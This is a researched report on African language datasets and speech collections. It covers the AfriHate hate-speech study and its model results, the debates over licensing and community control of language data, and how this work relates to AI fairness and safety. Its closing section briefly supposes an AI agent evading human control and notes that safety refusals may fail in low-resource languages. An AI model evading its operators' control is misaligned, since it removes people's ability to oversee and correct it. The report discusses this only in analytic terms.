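Recording speakers directly avoids much of that problem. African Next Voices, a project run by African universities and organisations, collected about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). The team released the first part in September 2025 for anyone to use. Osei has no documented role in the project. The Gates Foundation is the main funder and Meta also contributed, according to Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who lead the work. Africanews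 (2025) puts the Gates grant at $2.2 million.

The project's leaders say in Creamer Media's *African languages for AI* (2025) that every speaker gave informed consent and received fair pay, and that the recordings have clear data-rights terms. By contrast, people whose writing is scraped from the web usually don't know that anyone has collected it.

A dataset's total hours of speech can be misleading, much as sentence counts were. For Bambara, the project published 612 hours of raw recordings, but its prepared dataset has about 423. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) explains that the collectors deliberately limited the range of accents and concentrated on southern Mali, near the capital, to make training easier. The recordings of 512 speakers are a useful starting point, but a system trained on them may do worse elsewhere in the country. According to Google's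 *Introducing WAXAL*, the WAXAL collection has over 11,000 hours in 21 languages, but only about 1,250 of those hours are transcribed speech.

In its coverage of African Next Voices, Semafor also wrote, citing *Nature*, that ChatGPT recognises only 10–20% of requests in Hausa. That figure is doubtful because GPT-4o had correctly answered 67% of IrokoBench's Hausa multiple-choice questions a year earlier. The lower figure may come from an older model or a different kind of test.

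Ghana's main languages are missing from African Next Voices, which fits Azunre's complaint that large African projects pass them over. *The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) reports a collection that does include some, with 227 hours of Twi and 147 of Ewe. (Its co-author Jemimah Osei is not Salomey Osei.) For text, the team combined new translations from volunteers with existing collections, including CCAligned, and used automatic checks to remove suspicious translation pairs. Training a small model on this text greatly improved its translations in 31 languages, none of which it had been specifically trained on before.

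## Online abuse, control of data, and the fairness and safety debates

Social media companies moderate posts in African languages with software that sometimes misreads them, so some threats stay online and some harmless remarks are removed, according to Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025). Their study, *AfriHate*, covers hate speech and abusive language in 15 African languages. Osei is one of the 27 co-authors, so the study's claims are joint ones.

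The team writes that in many parts of the Global South companies either do not moderate posts or remove them because of keywords taken out of context. Moderators have also focused on prominent people and overlooked large campaigns against minorities. The team blames these failures on a lack of good data in local languages and the exclusion of local people from collecting, labelling and moderating posts.

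*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that Osei did not co-write, gives examples of both errors. It reports that in 2020 Meta's moderation algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time, presumably as a share of the posts it flagged, not of all posts. It also reports that Meta's moderation failed to flag hate speech and violent content in Ethiopia during the Tigray war.

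### How speakers collected and labelled the posts

Osei had already co-authored *AfriSenti* (2023), a dataset of posts from Twitter, now X, with Muhammad, Abdulmumin and others. Native speakers labeled more than 110,000 posts in 14 languages as positive, negative or neutral. Those labels cannot identify abuse, because a negative post can be harmless, such as a complaint about a power cut. AfriHate's annotators therefore chose between "hate", "abusive" and "neutral".

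Muhammad and colleagues defined hate speech for the models they tested as language that expresses hatred or encourages violence towards people because of something like their religion, ethnicity or gender. Their definition of abusive language covered swearing and name-calling. Annotators also recorded the target of each hateful post. The most common target was politics in Tigrinya, ethnicity in Twi and gender in Xhosa, so a filter designed around one country's slurs would miss much of the hate speech elsewhere.

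The posts date from 2012 to 2023. Twitter's search tool could recognise only two of the 15 languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched mainly by keyword, hashtag, account and location. Native speakers supplied lists of hateful or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more through an anonymous form.

Keywords were not enough to identify abuse. The Hausa word *aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria, but people in the south can use it as an insult. A keyword filter would have to either delete friendly greetings that contain the word or let real insults through. Most of the Hausa posts found by the first keyword search were neutral. The team therefore had speakers read a pool of posts and pick out those likely to be abusive. Three annotators then labelled each selected post, and the first reader's choice counted as a fourth vote.

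The finished dataset has 90,437 posts. Each language had three to 11 annotators and a native speaker who checked quality. Annotators earned more than the minimum wage and could quit at any time, since reading so much abuse can be distressing.

Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These are kappa scores, which correct for the agreement that random choices would produce:

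κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of matching labels and k is the number of labels. With three labels, the lowest score means that two annotators agreed about 64% of the time, and the highest means they agreed about 87% of the time. Some of the scores are high because speakers picked all the Twi and Kinyarwanda posts by hand while looking for abuse, and people agree more easily on posts chosen for being offensive.

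Speakers hand-picked the Twi data partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse, so it may underrepresent abuse from ordinary accounts. The team had criticised moderators for concentrating on prominent people.

### What the models missed

Muhammad and colleagues compared small models trained on the labelled posts with general language models given only instructions and up to 20 examples. The best small model was AfroXLMR-76L, which had also done well on IrokoBench. Trained on all 15 languages together, it averaged 74 out of 100, against 68 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. These averages give the three labels equal weight, while the study's headline averages of 78 and 71 appear to give more weight to common labels.

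The table shows F1 scores for five of the languages. For hate speech, for example, F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model finds with the share of its "hate" labels that are correct.

| Language | Posts labelled hate | Trained model: hate | Trained model: neutral | GPT-4o: hate | GPT-4o: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88 | 91 | 80 | 84 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 78 | 77 | 68 | 70 |
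| Twi | 443 | 60 | 40 | 54 | 48 |
| Hausa | 343 | 73 | 85 | 41 | 67 |
| Yoruba | 150 | 12 | 82 | 53 | 80 |

Local data usually helped, but only where there was enough of it. The trained model was almost useless at finding hate in Yoruba, because the dataset has only 150 examples and the team kept at least 100 of them for testing. GPT-4o was far better at finding hate in Yoruba.

The Twi data had too few harmless posts. Only 180 of the 3,901 posts are neutral, and again at least 100 of these went into the test. The trained model had so few examples of ordinary conversation to learn from that it probably mistook much of it for abuse. A company that used this model to moderate Ghanaian social media could easily delete innocent posts, which is one of the failures the team set out to fix. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the Twi posts would still not be typical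 of how people write.

The team recognizes the danger and states that models built with the data "should not be used for automated removal", and that native or near-native speakers should be involved in any system that uses them. These are concrete rules for responsible use, though they are again a joint statement and not Osei's alone.

### Who controls language data

Nothing forces a company to follow that rule. *AfriHate*, an AIMS catalogue entry for students, lists the dataset's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open licence that lets anyone use the material, including for profit.

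AfriSenti and AfriHate released their data openly. They included each annotator's individual labels as well as the posts, because a majority vote can hide disagreements between people of different backgrounds. Other researchers have already used AfriHate as a test in *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), a project to adapt models to African social media.

The AfriHate team mentions consent only for sharing annotators' demographic details. It replaced the usernames mentioned in posts with a placeholder, but reports no attempt to get consent from the people who wrote the posts. It also does not discuss whether speakers of a language should have a say in how others use the data. Osei's co-authorship shows that she took part in open releases, but not what she thinks of the alternatives.

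Some African researchers and lawyers want more control over data. They debated the issue on 26 June 2025 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations meeting on internet policy. The session's captions appear in IGF's *WS 323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystmes* (2025). Osei did not speak, but two of her AfriHate co-authors did: Lilian Wanzare of Maseno University in Kenya and Samuel Rutunda of Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan language-technology organisation.

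The session's starting point was CC0, a legal tool that lets anyone use a dataset for any purpose without conditions. In their description, also from IGF, the organisers warn that CC0 can weaken local control, though it makes collaboration easier.

Melissa Omino, who directs a centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Kenya, argued for community ownership. She distinguished the people who have kept a language alive from the developers who compile datasets in it. She thought individual consent was not enough because the use of a language affects everyone who speaks it. She wanted communities to be able to veto harmful uses and to benefit when someone profits. The communities she had consulted mostly wanted something lasting that everyone could use, rather than royalties.

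Omino also argued that if language data is free for all, local companies will be less able to invest in it and build models, because the market will "thoroughly thrash them". A large foreign company can use the same data with far more money and computing power. Azunre makes a similar complaint about Meta's translation model.

Elikplim Sabblah, who advises on AI in Ghana for the German development agency GIZ, argued that data and models should be open to all because proverbs and stories in African oral traditions have no individual owner. He also favoured considering alternative licences. But he said that such stories belong to the community, which could also support Omino's conclusion, since a community can share something freely among its members without giving it to every outsider.

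Wanzare took a middle position, arguing that open sharing and sharing the benefits "should not be mutually exclusive" and that no single licence would suit everyone. Deshni Govender, a South African specialist in law and technology, added that exploitation also happens within African countries, under the guise of open collaboration. She did not object to foreign money as such, and one of her examples of good practice was a Google grant to Ghana NLP that came with few conditions.

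Copyright law does little to help speakers. According to *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, whoever records a speaker owns the copyright in the recording. In it, Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, says that communities end up paying for products built on their own data.

Okorie and Omino (2025) propose a different licence, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL). CIPIT, Omino's centre, complains in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* that standard open licences treat all users of African datasets alike. NOODL has three tiers, and CIPIT explains that it lets African data stewards keep a say in how others use a dataset and impose conditions on commercial users.

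NOODL could give a Ghanaian group some bargaining power with a company like Meta. But the rights go to the stewards of the data, who are often researchers and may not pass the benefits on to speakers. It is also hard to say who could represent all speakers of a language. Swahili is widely spoken in at least seven countries, so no village or ministry could credibly veto a use of it on everyone's behalf. Community control is more practical for recordings from a few towns than for a dataset like AfriHate, whose posts come from strangers on a public website.

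Communities would also need to know what they are negotiating about. One panellist said that people asked for data first say "it is just my language", then become interested once they learn what developers can build with it. The captions attribute this to Viola Ochola, a Kenyan official, but the description of fieldwork suggests that Wanzare was speaking. Sabblah, by contrast, had met people in Ghana who were tired of contributing to data collection.

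### Where the work meets fairness and safety research

Fairness researchers ask whether a system works equally well for different groups, and AfriHate belongs to this tradition. If a filter works better in Swahili than in Twi, Twi speakers get less protection from abuse and are more likely to have innocent posts removed.

Safety researchers care about such errors too, but they also ask whether safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse to help build a weapon, work in every language. AfriHate did not test this, because its models only classified people's posts. The results still give some cause for concern, since a company that used a similar filter to check a chatbot's answers in Twi would have a weak safeguard.

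Safety researchers are also concerned with whether people can keep control of advanced AI. AfriHate does not address this, and searches found no record of Osei taking a position on catastrophic risk, pauses in AI development or particular laws.

Segun and colleagues bring fairness and safety together by defining safety broadly. They adopt the three categories of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in 2025: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. They count bias and failed content moderation as malfunctions, and job losses and electronic waste among the systemic risks. Four of the researchers work at KNUST, where Osei studied.

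Their most persuasive example is Ethiopia, where, they write, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict during the Tigray war. When hate speech worsens a war, a filter's poor performance in Tigrinya is a problem of physical safety as well as fairness.

They also treat dependence on foreign technology and data as a safety risk, which connects the white paper to the argument over licences. Scott Timcke, a co-author, includes data dependency in his proposals, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports that a speaker at a February 2026 roundtable listed AI that extracts African data while the value accumulates elsewhere among the outcomes to avoid.

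A definition this broad can hide differences between problems. Under a heading that includes "loss of control", Segun and colleagues discuss autonomous drones, private military contractors and armed groups that might seize or misuse AI. They say little there about AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, a problem that needs different solutions. Better Twi data would make moderation fairer but would not stop an AI agent from evading human control. Nor would control ensure fairness, since a system that always did what its operators wanted could still serve Twi speakers badly.

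The two fields overlap most clearly in testing. Segun and colleagues call for an early-warning system with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. AfriHate could supply part of the benchmarking for 15 languages, but someone would still have to write tests of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. Their white paper also proposes an African AI safety institute, stronger protection of human rights, public education and an annual African Union forum.

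When the white paper appeared in August 2025, only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and no African country had a dedicated safety institute. In a talk reported in the University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Segun warned against copying the European Union's AI Act without adapting it, and said that laws without enforcement can create an illusion of protection.

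International coordination has a similar weakness. In July 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, argued that AI would remain safe as it spread between countries if they aligned how they test it and measure its risks. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, replied that Guterres was assuming countries already agree on what safety is. If the shared tests are mostly in English, a system could pass them all without anyone checking how it handles Twi.
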